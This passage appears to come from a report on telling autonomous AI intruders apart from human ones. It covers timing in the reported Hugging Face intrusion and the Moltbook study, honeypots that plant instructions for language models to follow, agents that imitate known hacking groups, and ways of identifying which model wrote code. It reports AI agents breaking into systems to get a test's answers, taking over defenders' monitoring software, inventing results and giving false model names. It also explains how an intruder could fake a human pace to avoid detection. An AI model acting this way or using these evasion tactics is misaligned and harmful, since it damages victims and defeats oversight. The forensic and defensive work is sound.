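| Spacing between actions | Longer after long output | Fixed, or random within set limits | Depends on how long the model and the command take |
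| Parallel sessions | Roughly one per person | Any number, all following one plan | Any number, each following its own course |
| Unbroken running | Needs shifts | Months | Until the task, the budget or the operator ends it |

An agent is slower than a script because the model has to process the last result before the harness can run the next command. A very high peak rate therefore points to ordinary software, and the investigator still has to find out what started it. Speed is most informative when it is a quick response to something unforeseen. In the Hamburg log, for example, the next command came three seconds after a list of 400 names.

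### The rate in the Hugging Face log

Hugging Face later published a detailed reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), and Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces its summary. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Over those 107.8 hours, the average was 163 actions an hour, or one every 22 seconds.

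The average hides large differences between days. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) lists the daily counts, from which the gaps follow:

| Day in July 2026 | Recovered actions | Hours covered | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 | 3,779 | 21.5 | 21 seconds |
| Friday 10 | 1,135 | 24 | 76 seconds |
| Saturday 11 | 7,677 | 24 | 11 seconds |
| Sunday 12 | 3,892 | 24 | 22 seconds |
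| Monday 13 | 1,130 | 14.2 | 45 seconds |

Suppose a skilled intruder needs 30 seconds to read a result, choose the next command and type it. Matching Saturday's pace would then take three people working at all times, or nine people in three shifts. One person could easily have kept up Friday's pace. A team using scripts would need fewer people, since one typed line can set off hundreds of actions. The rate alone therefore doesn't rule out a well-staffed human group.

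The true rate was probably higher, because the count covers only the actions that investigators could recover and the period measured includes time the agent spent outside Hugging Face's systems. The agent spent roughly two and a half days inside, according to the opening of the timeline, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The last 62 hours of the log, which roughly match that period if it ended with the final action, average one action every 18 seconds, a rate the nine people could still keep up.

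The rate also depends on what is counted. Hugging Face grouped the 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters, or one cluster a minute. Most victims would have had fewer actions to count, because Hugging Face had the agent's own logs, which it retrieved from an outside server the agent had used as a base.

*Dead drops in public* (SC World, 2026), a security vendor's analysis, covers 544 files that the agent left in two public repositories. The agent uploaded them between 17:01 UTC on Saturday and 01:38 on Sunday, at about one file a minute. The vendor collected these times itself, so they independently support Hugging Face's account of a busy Saturday. But the uploads span only eight and a half hours, the length of one long working shift, so they can't show whether the intruder ever slept.

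The case for autonomous operation is stronger when duration, adaptation and parallelism appear together, because each alone can have a human explanation. People working in shifts can explain activity that lasts four and a half days. Daily totals can't show whether the activity paused each night, so hourly counts would be better evidence. A weekend peak is also weak evidence, because human intruders like to work when security staff are off duty. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

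Adaptation is hard to reconcile with a script. In *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face and kept exploring*, his account of the timeline for Business Standard, Shivam reports that the investigators found thousands of small decisions, one after another, and that the AI changed tactics when earlier attempts failed. People adapt too, but if they are directing the work, someone has to attend to each parallel line of it. The first disclosure described activity spread across "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes" (isolated computing environments). In Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, independent researchers later put the number of agents at 700.

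The 17,600 actions average about 25 for each of the 700 agents, or roughly one every four hours. This average is crude, because some agents presumably worked hard for a short time and others did little, but it suggests that the campaign was fast because there were many agents, rather than because any one of them was quick. Nine people could have typed that many commands, but they would have struggled to keep track of hundreds of separate lines of work, each adjusted according to its own results.

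### The Moltbook study

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum that admits only AI agents, opened in late January 2026. It made international news when its agents appeared to claim consciousness, start a religion and declare hostility to humanity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tried to establish from the timing of activity which agents people had prompted, using 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 accounts over fourteen days.

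Findings by the security company Wiz gave good reason to doubt the agents' independence. Wiz found that the platform's database was open to anyone and that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents the platform claimed. Anyone with an agent's key could post as that agent.

Li's method relies on the agents' schedule. They run on OpenClaw, the personal-assistant software that Gruber and Hilgert examined. OpenClaw wakes an agent on a schedule that its developers call a heartbeat, and Moltbook's instructions set a minimum of four hours between checks. At each check, the agent reads the forum, may post, and then goes idle until the next one. A person can tell an agent to post at any time, so Li expected human involvement to make the gaps between posts irregular.

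To measure irregularity, Li used the coefficient of variation, which compares the spread of the gaps with their average length:

CoV = (standard deviation of the gaps) / (mean gap)

Two invented accounts show how it behaves. Both post six times in 20 hours, so their mean gap is the same.

| Account | Gaps between posts (hours) | Mean | Standard deviation | CoV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.2, 3.8 | 4.0 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
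| B | 0.2, 9.0, 0.5, 0.3, 10.0 | 4.0 | 4.50 | 1.13 |

Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1.0 as human-influenced, and left those in between unclassified. Account A would count as autonomous and account B as human-influenced. The calculation needs at least five posts, which only 9,838 accounts had. Of these, 15.3% fell in the autonomous range, 54.8% in the human-influenced range and 29.9% in the middle. The other 82% of accounts had too few posts to classify, so Li could call under 3% of all accounts autonomous.

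The lower threshold excludes some agents that no one is prompting. Suppose an agent wakes exactly every four hours and posts with probability p each time. The mean gap between its posts is 4/p hours and the standard deviation is 4√(1 − p)/p, so the CoV is √(1 − p). An agent that posts at half of its checks has a CoV of 0.71, which puts it in the middle group. Its CoV falls below 0.5 only if it posts at more than three-quarters of its checks.

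The accounts that did score below 0.5 are also puzzling. Li reports that they posted a median of 11.3 times a day, but a four-hour minimum between checks allows only six checks a day. Posting several times per check would mix short and long gaps, which would raise the score. Many of these accounts were probably running on some other timer, perhaps set by a customised agent or a plain script.

Li had no list of accounts that people were known to have prompted, so the main test of the method relied on an unplanned shutdown. Moltbook went offline on 31 January because of the open database and came back on 3 February. Li calls this a 44-hour shutdown, although the start and end times in the paper are almost 68 hours apart. The restart cancelled every agent's credentials, and operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart,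 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concluded that the agents with active human operators had returned first, as the method predicts.

This test is much weaker than Li suggests. All agents needed a person to reconnect them, so a quick return shows that an operator was paying attention but not that the operator was writing the posts. The paper also gives the opposite account, in which scheduled agents resumed before human operators did and raised the autonomous share to 47.9% for 3 to 6 February. The overall figure of 36.9% also does not match the 54.8% in the main results.

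The shutdown may have produced the result. Suppose an agent posts every four hours whenever the platform is up, and its record has four gaps of 4 hours and one of 72 from the shutdown. Its mean gap is 17.6 hours, the standard deviation is 27.2 and the CoV is 1.55, so Li's threshold would class a perfectly regular agent as human-influenced. Li describes removing gaps of under a second but doesn't mention removing the gap from the shutdown. If it stayed in, accounts that had posted before the shutdown would look irregular for that reason alone, and those accounts were probably the first to return.

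Li also traced six viral themes to the first account to post each one and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Only four of those accounts had a timing score, three of them irregular and one in the middle range. Since 15.3% of scored accounts were autonomous, four picked at random would include no autonomous one about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). The themes became rarer after the restart, with hostility to humans falling by a factor of seven, and Li interprets this as a sign that they had needed human effort. This decline is better evidence than the tracing, though news interest and the mix of users had also changed.

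The study has stronger evidence about its account farms. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments in the initial period, nearly all on 5 February. They posted 118,199 comments that day, or 82 a minute, which is too fast for typing. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and three-quarters of the gaps were under a minute. Li infers that one person ran all four accounts with a script that worked through the posts in order.

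The rate and coordination of the comments suggest that a script posted them. The evidence that one person ran all four accounts is mixed. Their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, and Li concedes that this counts against a single operator. In later data, the gaps between one account's comments fell to a tenth of a second or less. The most machine-like timing on Moltbook therefore came from accounts that Li believes a person was directing.

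Li finished the paper in under three weeks, relied heavily on AI tools for the data work, and warns that errors may remain. Li expects the method to work on other platforms, but it can't easily be applied to intrusions, because an agent breaking into a network has no four-hour schedule to depart from. In a honeypot log, regular gaps traditionally suggest a script and irregular ones a person, whereas Li takes regular gaps as the sign of an autonomous AI. The Hamburg log has gaps of 3, 3, 3, 4 and 3 seconds, giving a CoV of 0.13, which is very regular but doesn't show whether a script or an agent produced it.

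### Imitating a human rhythm

A scheduling program can keep a steady rhythm automatically, and Li acknowledges as a limitation that operators could schedule their prompts. Li argues that such a rhythm is hard to fake because keeping to four-hour intervals over dozens of posts takes sustained effort, but that may be true only for a person who keeps the schedule by hand.

Investigators worry about an AI faking its timing to pass for a person. Bollinger and colleagues asked three experts about detecting AI by its timing, and all three doubted the idea. The cybersecurity professional noted that attackers already randomise their timing. The cybersecurity researcher expected a rogue AI to keep human hours, working in the daytime and pausing overnight. The AI safety researcher thought an AI might not need to disguise its timing, since an agent without a deadline could divide a large job into ordinary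 steps whose timing would look human anyway. Bollinger and colleagues rate timing "low" as a basis for detection, below how an attacker makes decisions ("medium") and what the attacker produces ("high").

The ranking is probably right, but it is based on three people's judgement, and other interviewees in the same study were more hopeful about timing. One listed agents that run around the clock as a useful anomaly, and another suggested looking for posts that appear within a single millisecond. Bollinger and colleagues still expect timing to catch unsophisticated cases.

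Imitating human pace also slows an intruder down. At one command every 30 seconds for eight hours a day, an intruder posing as one person would need 18 working days to carry out the 17,600 actions at Hugging Face, instead of four and a half calendar days. That would give a defender about three more weeks to notice. An intruder could avoid the delay by spreading the work over many stolen accounts, each with a believable human pace, but the defender would then have more accounts to detect. Random pauses of a few seconds are easy to add, so irregular gaps in a log are weak evidence of a human operator. An intruder who moves through a network in minutes can't also imitate a person's normal working day.

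Two-thirds of the recovered actions by the Hugging Face agents fell on Saturday and Sunday, so their activity was not limited to the working week. It is hard to say whether other agents will show the same pattern. These agents were trying to finish a test, and an operator who wants to stay hidden for months has more reason to slow an agent down.

### Timing and the choice of target

Timing can sometimes suggest human supervision. Bollinger and colleagues suggest that a human-directed AI has a "hybrid tempo", with pauses while the operator waits for results before giving the next instruction. Regular eight-hour silences might also occur because the person who approves the AI's actions is asleep. Such pauses would be evidence about execution autonomy if investigators could rule out slow commands, outages and usage limits.

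Speed and rhythm would not show who chose the victim. An operator can name a company in one sentence and leave the agent to work for days without a pause. Another might interrupt every hour to approve a software installation and fail to notice that the agent has moved on to someone else's server. Li accepts a similar limit for Moltbook, where the method is meant to detect human influence but can't show its purpose.

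Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an intrusion with much the same tempo as the one at Hugging Face. In its account, a person set the objectives and made the consequential decisions, while AI agents broke into a company, adapting as they went and sharing results with one another. According to CraftedSignal's *Autonomous Agentic AI-Driven Enterprise Intrusion* (2026), the agents finished in under 10 hours, where a human red team would typically need about two weeks. That makes them about 34 times faster if the two weeks are counted around the clock, but only eight times faster if they are ten working days of eight hours. The agents at Hugging Face were just as persistent and also worked in parallel, but no person had picked the company.

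## What other behaviour points to an AI system rather than a person?

An intruder's commands, programs and reactions to failure can be better evidence than its timing of whether it is an AI system or a person. A language model writes fluent text very cheaply, sometimes produces plausible but false statements, and can keep retrying long after most people would give up. Each of these properties can leave traces that are unusual for a person but don't rule one out.

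### Signs in what the intruder writes

An AI agent may invent details, such as trying a password that appears in none of the files it has read or reporting a theft that never happened. Anthropic found invented and overstated results in its 2025 espionage case. The victim sees only the failed logins, perhaps to accounts that never existed. The false report goes to the operator, and the AI provider can read it if it keeps the logs. But people also guess account names and try old passwords from leaked collections, and extortionists often exaggerate what they have stolen. An invented name is stronger evidence of an AI when the intruder already had the correct one, as with the "Contract" folder in the Hamburg log.

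People seldom write explanatory comments in attack code that runs only once, because nobody is expected to read it later, but language models often do. *Four ways AI has fundamentally changed the threat landscape in 2026* (Morin, 2026) describes an extortion operation that the cloud security company Sysdig calls JADEPUFFER and attributes to an AI agent. The operation's programs contained step-by-step explanations in plain language, which Morin considers one of the most obvious ways to recognise code from a language model. Only someone who recovers the code can see these comments, and they can't show whether an AI system ran the attack, because a person who uses a chatbot's program leaves the same comments.

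Morin also reports that in June 2026, attackers asked models for code to exploit particular software flaws, and the flaws' catalogue numbers appeared in the passwords and log entries that the code created. The victim can therefore see a fragment of the prompt, but it identifies a flaw, not a company. Morin expects attackers to start faking such traces.

### Signs in how the intruder works

When a command fails, an agent's harness sends the error message to the model, which can revise the command. JADEPUFFER failed to log in to a server and ran a corrected 15-line program 31 seconds later. A victim that records commands can see this. One quick recovery is weak evidence, because an experienced person may recognise the error, and someone using a chatbot could paste in the message and get a fix almost as fast. Dozens of such corrections over several hours are harder to explain in either of these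 ways.

Another sign is doing far more than the task needs. A cybersecurity professional told Bollinger and colleagues that human attackers do the minimum because their time and energy are limited. To hide what a program does, a person might disguise one function and rename a few variables, whereas an AI might disguise the entire codebase. The victim can see this in the recovered files. But software that disguises whole programs has existed for decades, and a person can run it with one command.

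The same interviewee expected a rogue AI to show the skill of a leading state agency while pursuing insignificant objectives. Expert labour is expensive, so people tend to save it for valuable targets, but an agent's skill costs the same whatever target its operator chooses. This sign is hard to use because the victim can judge the attacker's skill but usually has to guess the goal. An attack on a small supplier may be a step towards attacking its largest customer, and some people break into systems to show off. The Hugging Face intrusion fits the description well, since the agents were trying to get the answers to a test, but this became clear only when OpenAI explained it.

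Human criminals often buy stolen passwords or rent infrastructure from one another, and these deals can leave traces on criminal markets before an attack. A cybersecurity researcher in the same study thought that an AI could carry out the whole operation without such deals. Companies that monitor the markets are better placed than the victim to notice that the traces are missing. Missing traces are the weakest of these signs, because nobody monitors every private sale and state agencies can do everything in-house. An operator can also buy a password and give it to an AI agent, so a purchase doesn't rule out an autonomous AI.

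### The Arcadia Impact framework

In a study for Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, Bollinger and colleagues group the signs other than timing into decision patterns (rated "medium") and output patterns (rated "high").

Decision patterns get only a medium rating because the interviewees saw almost nothing distinctive in single steps. They expected that over a whole operation, an autonomous AI would depend less on other criminals and make some choices no sensible attacker would. An AI safety researcher gave the example of an AI that tried to submit fabricated research to an open-source project. He thought the earliest rogue AIs might act strangely, repeating patterns from their training data.

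Output patterns include excessive thoroughness, skill out of proportion to the goal, and a lack of traces on criminal markets. The study lists an AI's ability to carry out a whole attack alone as a decision pattern and the resulting lack of market traces as an output pattern, so it rates much the same evidence medium in one group and high in the other.

The three interviewees behind the ratings had no confirmed case to draw on, and the researcher said he was not fully equipped to judge the question empirically. Two months after the study appeared, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) documented how OpenAI's agents had coordinated the Hugging Face intrusion, but one case is not enough to test the ratings.

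The framework also aims to separate autonomous AI from AI under human direction, and the high rating looks too generous for that purpose. Excessive thoroughness is evidence about who did the work, and an agent left alone will be just as thorough whether or not its operator named a company.

An interviewee in the same study suggested that a rogue agent would repair the flaw it had used, to keep other intruders out. Human criminals have done this for years for the same reason, so Bollinger and colleagues are wrong to describe it as having no direct human equivalent.

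### Sysdig's database case

Sysdig's *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) makes an unusually detailed argument for inferring an AI agent's involvement from commands alone. It analyses an intrusion on 10 May 2026 in which the attacker broke into an internet-facing server running marimo, a programming tool, and collected cloud credentials. The attacker used these to fetch a key to a second server, and from there copied an internal database.

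Clark attributes the steps after the break-in to an AI agent, mainly because of four features of the eight sessions on the second server, which together lasted 113 seconds. He does not rely on speed, parallel sessions or the use of many network addresses, because sophisticated scripts have all of these.

| Feature | Clark's explanation | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker copied a table called "credential", though nothing on the server identified the application | A model guessed the name from similar applications | The attacker had requested a list of tables eight seconds earlier |
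| A comment in Chinese, "See what else we can do", opened a block of commands | The model's planning text leaked into its commands | A person's note, or a chatbot's comment that a person pasted in |
| The commands separated and shortened their output and discarded error messages | A program had to read the output and fit it into a model's limited context | A careful programmer's habits, or chatbot-written commands |
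| Later commands reused passwords and names from earlier output | A model read the output and chose what to use next | A script that extracts these values |

The table name is weaker evidence than Clark suggests. If the list of tables included "credential", the attacker didn't have to guess it, and a person can read a short list in eight seconds. The formatting is better evidence. Clark counts five formatting habits and concedes that any one of them can appear in well-made human scripts, but he considers the answer "clear-cut" when all five appear together. The five habits are not independent clues, though, because someone who wanted compact output for another program to process would probably adopt most of them at once.

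Clark argues that a person could have written the Chinese comment, but not while sending commands from six addresses less than a second apart. But in the same passage he gives the interval as ten seconds. The service that relayed the commands can also change the addresses automatically, so a person wouldn't need to attend to them.

The report's other timings also conflict. Clark writes that the attack took under an hour, but his timeline runs for almost 69 minutes, from 18:23:44 to 19:32:23. He gives the gap before the attacker first used the stolen cloud credentials as 48 minutes in one place and four in another. The length matters because Morin, his colleague at Sysdig, argues that human involvement leaves noticeable breaks in an attack and that an agent "doesn't pause". By that standard, if the gap was 48 minutes, a person may well have stepped in between the break-in and the theft. Clark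 thinks the attacker was moving the credentials from one set of tools to another during the gap.

An agent most likely ran the final two minutes, because a person would have had to read, choose and paste a new block of commands about every 14 seconds without a mistake. The evidence that an agent ran the rest of the attack is weaker, but Alger (2026) wrote in Security Magazine that AI had driven the attack entirely. The distinction between partly and entirely AI-driven attacks matters in JADEPUFFER, where Morin writes that a human pointed the AI at its target.

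### Palisade Research's decoy

Defenders can also test intruders. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the hacking abilities of AI systems, built a honeypot with text planted for language models to read. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes how they modified Cowrie, a common honeypot program, and ran it at ten internet addresses in various countries. They gave some servers names that suggested government sites and made them easy to find through search engines that hackers use.

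Reworr and Volkov planted the text in the login greeting, in the output of ordinary commands and in files. One line described a secret command whose key was the name of the first US president. A simple script ignores such a line, while a language model may well follow it. Visitors that complied were then asked to reveal their purpose or original instructions. An honest answer would have given a victim direct evidence of where the intent came from, but in the clearest case they describe, the visitor did not reveal its instructions.

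People can answer the question too, so Reworr and Volkov also timed the replies. In their tests, agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o typically answered within 1.7 seconds, faster than a person can read and type. Most ordinary bots were just as fast, so a quick reply pointed to an AI agent only if it was also correct. One visitor followed the planted instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, so the researchers judged that it was probably a person.

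By January 2025, after about three months, the honeypot had recorded 8,130,731 interactions and eight visits that passed the instruction test. Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, the project's public dashboard, lists 16,629,593 interactions up to December 2025 and 14 such visits, three of which also passed the timing test. The 14 visits came from seven addresses, two of them almost identical, so there may have been fewer than seven operators.

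The rate fell from about one visit per million interactions in the first period to one per 1.4 million afterwards, although AI agents became much more capable in 2025. With so few cases, the drop may be chance. The test may also have become less sensitive, because newer models are better at ignoring planted instructions and a model that reasons for several seconds before acting fails the timing test. An agent working at the pace of the Hamburg log, with three or four seconds between commands, would count as "potential" but never as "confirmed". The operators of the best agents may also not be interested in the honeypot, which imitates a poorly protected server.

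Agents that add delays to seem human would still appear among the potential cases, according to *Hunting for AI Hackers*, an account of the project by one of the paper's authors.

Later decoys have had mixed results. daily.dev's undated summary, *Catching AI red teamers in the wild using reverse prompt injection*, describes a decoy website that logged 58 requests in 19 minutes from one exit point of the anonymity network Tor. The visitor switched tools, changed strategy and picked up fake passwords hidden in the page's code, which the researcher took as signs of an AI agent. But the requests averaged about one every 20 seconds, which a person could easily manage.

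*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) responds to the fact that models increasingly resist planted instructions and that agents can learn to recognise decoys. In a test it cites, one hacking agent identified common honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt listed the telltale signs, and in 19% when it didn't. The paper's own decoys work without hijacking the agent. One imitates a system that releases passwords only to users who first write a record of the change they want to make. The researchers mainly want to find out which model wrote the record, and their results so far come from agents they ran themselves.

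### Agents that imitate known hacking groups

Investigators often identify hacking groups by the tools and methods they prefer. MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps a public catalogue of these, with a profile for each known group. In *Synthetic APTs* (2026), Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used the profiles to test whether AI agents could pass for five groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea. They wrote a prompt from each group's profile and gave it to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents then attacked two simulated networks, each defended by another AI, in 20 runs.

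The agent began all 20 attacks by scanning for machines, looking for running services and guessing passwords, whichever group it was supposed to be. The attacks differed only when the agent got deep into a network, which it did in all ten runs on the less protected one. In those runs, 55% to 80% of the techniques each agent used also appeared in its group's profile. For the North Korean group Lazarus, the figure was 21 of 38.

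Balassone and colleagues conclude that anyone with a suitable model can now imitate a state's hackers and that this undermines identification by technique, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. They scored the agents against the same profiles they had used to write the prompts, and they don't report how well each agent matched the four groups it was not imitating. Many groups share common techniques, so an agent with no assigned group might also score 55%. The agents also left out many features that make real groups recognisable, including custom malware, encrypted command and control, and efforts to remove evidence. At one point, Balassone and colleagues write that the agents' traces bore little resemblance to their assigned profiles and were "too generic" to tell apart.

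The uniform opening is not a reliable sign of AI, because the experiment had no human attackers for comparison and human intruders also commonly scan networks and guess passwords. A more distinctive behaviour, seen in eight of the ten successful attacks, was that the agents took over the defenders' monitoring software, using passwords that nobody had changed, and sent their commands through it. Every attacker ran on the same model, and all the main runs used the same harness, so this behaviour may be specific to that combination rather than typical of AI agents in general.

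A match with a known group's techniques is now weaker evidence that the group carried out an intrusion, because a model can read the group's public profile and copy its techniques. Custom malware and private infrastructure are harder to copy and should count for more. Officials who blame a foreign agency for an intrusion usually assume that it also chose the target, so a mistake could mislead a government about whose intent was behind the attack as well as who carried it out.

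## Can investigators tell which language model was used?

Hugging Face was sure that an AI agent had broken in, but at first it could not tell which model the agent ran on. Knowing the model helps a victim mainly by narrowing down which companies might have the prompts. Investigators can try to identify the model in five ways.

| Method | What the investigator needs | What it can identify |
|---|---|---|
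| Classifying code or text by style | Something the intruder wrote, and samples from every candidate model | The model or its family |
| Questioning a live system | A way to send it messages and read the answers | The model, often the version |
| Reading a watermark | A mark the developer added beforehand, and usually a secret key | The developer |
| Analysing web traffic | Detailed records of a visit to a website | The agent software |
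| Searching a provider's logs | Distinctive text, and a provider that kept its logs | The session and account |

### Classifying code by its style

Language models differ in how they write code. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Code Fingerprints* that Claude tended to use longer variable names than ChatGPT, Qwen wrote the shortest programs and ChatGPT added the fewest comments. To identify which model wrote a program, researchers collect programs from several models, label each with its source and train a classifier, a smaller model that learns from these examples to predict the source of new programs.

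For *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025), Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues had eight models write C programs for 4,000 tasks. With five of the models as candidates, their best classifier named the right one 95.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Comments were an important clue, as removing them lowered another classifier's accuracy from 92.7% to 85.5%. The 4,000 tasks were variations on only 300 templates, so the test was easier than a real case if versions of the same template appeared in both the training and the test programs.

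Identifying the model gets harder with more candidates. Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, collected 50,000 programs from 20 models. Their classifier was right 95.8% of the time with five OpenAI models as candidates, 93.6% with ten models and 86.0% with all twenty. (The abstract gives slightly higher figures for ten and twenty.) With twenty candidates, accuracy fell only to 83.6% after a tool had shortened the names in the code, and to 79.9% after one tool had scrambled the code and another had partly restored it. The researchers conclude that the classifier relies on the structure of a program as well as its surface features. But they apparently trained a new classifier for each kind of edited code, and an investigator may not know which editing tool an intruder used.

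Neither team tested code that someone had disguised on purpose, for example by telling one model to write like another. Bisztray and colleagues cite earlier work on human programmers in which deliberate edits misled two leading classifiers in 99% of attempts.

Guo and colleagues ran a fairer test, because they used 228 of their 2,869 tasks only for testing. They report the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the classifier's matches that are correct) and recall (the share of a model's programs that the classifier finds).

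F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 80 programs come from model X, and a classifier attributes 100 programs to X, 60 of them correctly. Its precision for X is 0.60, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 is 0.67. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all categories, so a rare model counts as much as a common one.

Guo and colleagues identified which of four model families had written a piece of code with an F1 of 0.98 when the code had comments and 0.93 when it didn't. The score fell to 0.70 when they trained the classifier on C, Go and Java and tested it on Python without comments. It was also lower on easy tasks, which often have one standard solution that every model writes. In mathematics and logic, F1 was 0.85 on easy tasks and 0.90 on harder ones. The same problem could arise in intrusions, where the evidence may be a few one-line commands that any model or person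 would write the same way.

Results were far worse on the most varied test, *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026), which has two million code samples in nine programming languages, from people and from 77 models in 11 families. The best classifier had a macro F1 of 0.33. It recognised 99.6% of the human code but only 7% of DeepSeek's, and it mistook almost half of the code from StarCoder, a family of open models, for human work. Averaged over all the classifiers, macro F1 was 0.15 for models in the training data and 0.05 for new models from the same families, which is about as good as guessing. Orel and colleagues used standard classifiers with little training and weren't trying to maximise the score, so higher scores are probably possible. Their results don't cover programs of fewer than six lines.

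New models are probably the most serious problem in practice. Tihanyi and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier assumes one of 20 candidate models wrote the code. If a newer model wrote it, the classifier will still pick one of the 20, perhaps with high confidence.

Asking a chatbot which model wrote a piece of code is less reliable than using a trained classifier. *Style, Not Self* (2026) tested how well five commercial models could identify which model wrote a Python program. Their best result was 82% accuracy, on a pair of models whose programs could be told apart 89% of the time by length alone. On two other pairs, every judge did worse than chance because it could tell the two styles apart but matched them to the wrong models.

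### Rare models and false matches

A classifier can have high accuracy and still be almost unable to identify which model wrote a sample. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Chauhan and Nur, 2026) describes an entry in a research competition where people wrote 88.4% of the samples and ten model families wrote the rest. One version of the system had an accuracy of 88.4% but a macro F1 of 0.086. A program that answered "human" every time would have the same accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.085. Giving the rare categories more weight in training raised the system's macro F1 to 0.345.

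The opposite problem arises when investigators search for files written by a rarely used model. Suppose they have 10,000 malicious files, and their classifier recognises 95% of that model's files and correctly rejects 95% of all others.

| | The model wrote 1% of the files | The model wrote 20% of the files |
|---|---|---|
| Files by the model | 100 | 2,000 |
| Correct matches | 95 | 1,900 |
| False matches | 495 | 400 |
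| Share of matches that are correct | 16% | 83% |

If the model is rare, five out of six matches are false, even though the classifier is "95% accurate" in both columns. The laboratory studies with the highest scores used equal numbers of programs from each model, so with five candidates, each model had written 20% of the programs. Nobody knows each model's share in real intrusions.

If a second file from the same intrusion also matches, and the classifier's errors on the two files are independent, the probability rises from 16% to about 78%. The errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because a person whose habits resemble the model's would probably cause false matches on both files.

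### Questions and decoys

If investigators can talk to a system, they can ask questions that different models answer differently. *LLMmap* (2024) introduced this approach, called active fingerprinting. It sends an application a fixed set of questions and compares the answers with those of known models. This would suit a chatbot on a fraudulent website, since anyone can type messages to it. When access is restricted, *Invisible Traces* (2025) adds a second classifier that works from the system's ordinary replies. Investigators usually can't question an intruder's agent or read its replies, because the victim sees only the effects of its actions.

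Pasquini and colleagues built decoys that offer a way around this. A decoy asks for written records and can also require a connecting program to name its model, which many agents do. The system accepts the name if it is plausible and otherwise uses the writing style to identify the model. On two decoys, it identified the right model out of 15 at least 90% of the time, but this partly depended on agents naming their models truthfully. When the researchers told agents running on six of the models to give a false name, the names became useless, but the writing still helped to identify the models.

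The decoys can also help identify the harness. Some harnesses mask passwords before the model sees them, so an agent that tries to log in with the masked version is probably running on one of these. Other tests measure how long a harness lets a command run and whether it runs several at once. Pasquini and colleagues identified the correct harness out of four candidates 92% of the time. They also checked their style classifiers on harnesses or kinds of task that were missing from the training data, which makes the result more credible than a test on familiar material. The decoys help a victim only if they were in place before the intruder arrived.

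Commands alone may be enough to identify the model family in some cases. Pasquini and colleagues describe another study that did this for 98% of sessions, using the commands typed on a honeypot. However, the study had only seven candidates and one scenario, and its test sessions closely resembled its training sessions.

### Agent software in web traffic

Websites can record much more about a visitor than a server that only receives commands can. For *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a site with small tasks, such as submitting an email address or finding a button that appears only under the mouse pointer. They sent six AI agents through it 30 times each. Three were the open-source programs AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern, and the other three came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Thirty people did the same tasks, and three crawlers, which collect web pages automatically,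 visited 30 times each.

| Layer | What the site records | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Gaps between requests, time spent on each page | 0.85 |
| TLS (encryption) | Options the browser offers when it opens a secure connection | 0.74 |
| HTTP headers | Details the browser sends about itself with each request | 0.79 |
| Behaviour | Mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes, scrolling | 1.00 |

A classifier that used all four layers made no mistakes. Kang and colleagues claim this result for agents, people and crawlers, but they left crawlers out of the behaviour and combined scores because crawlers don't trigger mouse or keyboard events. This matters little, since the other layers identified crawlers almost perfectly. The combined macro F1 was just over 0.60 when the classifier used only a visitor's first three requests. That may be enough to decide whether to show a visitor a sensitive page,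 but it is weak evidence in an investigation.

The perfect score may not carry over to other websites. For each agent, the classifier learned from 29 visits and was tested on a thirtieth with the same site, instructions and software version. Kang and colleagues did not test newer versions and expect accuracy to decline as agents change. The human visitors apparently all used the researchers' laptop, so the classifier may partly have recognised the laptop. When the researchers removed features that could identify a visitor's device or network, the F1 for people on the TLS layer fell from 0.97 to 0.84, although the combined score stayed at 1.00. Timing alone was worst at recognising people, with an F1 of 0.54.

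Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had nearly identical TLS and HTTP features, and only their behaviour, such as mouse movements, distinguished them reliably. An intruder that sends commands to a server makes no mouse movements, so this evidence would be missing from most intrusion logs.

The method identifies the agent software, not the model behind it. The classifier distinguished the three open-source agents even though they all ran on GPT-5.4-mini. An operator who switched models might leave much the same traces.

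### Watermarks

The methods described so far rely on traits that a model already has. *AdaptPrint* (2026) distinguishes these fingerprints from watermarks, which are signals that the developer adds on purpose. In a common design, a secret key divides the possible next words or symbols (tokens) into a favoured and an unfavoured half at each step, and the model chooses more often from the favoured half. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the favoured tokens.

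Suppose 130 of a text's 200 tokens come from the favoured half. Without a watermark, the expected number is 100, and fewer than one text in 10,000 would reach 130 by chance. In a 20-token text, the same proportion is 13 tokens, which about one unmarked text in eight would reach. Short samples are therefore as much of a problem for watermarks as for style analysis. Code is harder to watermark than prose because a wrong symbol can stop a program from working, which leaves the model fewer free choices.

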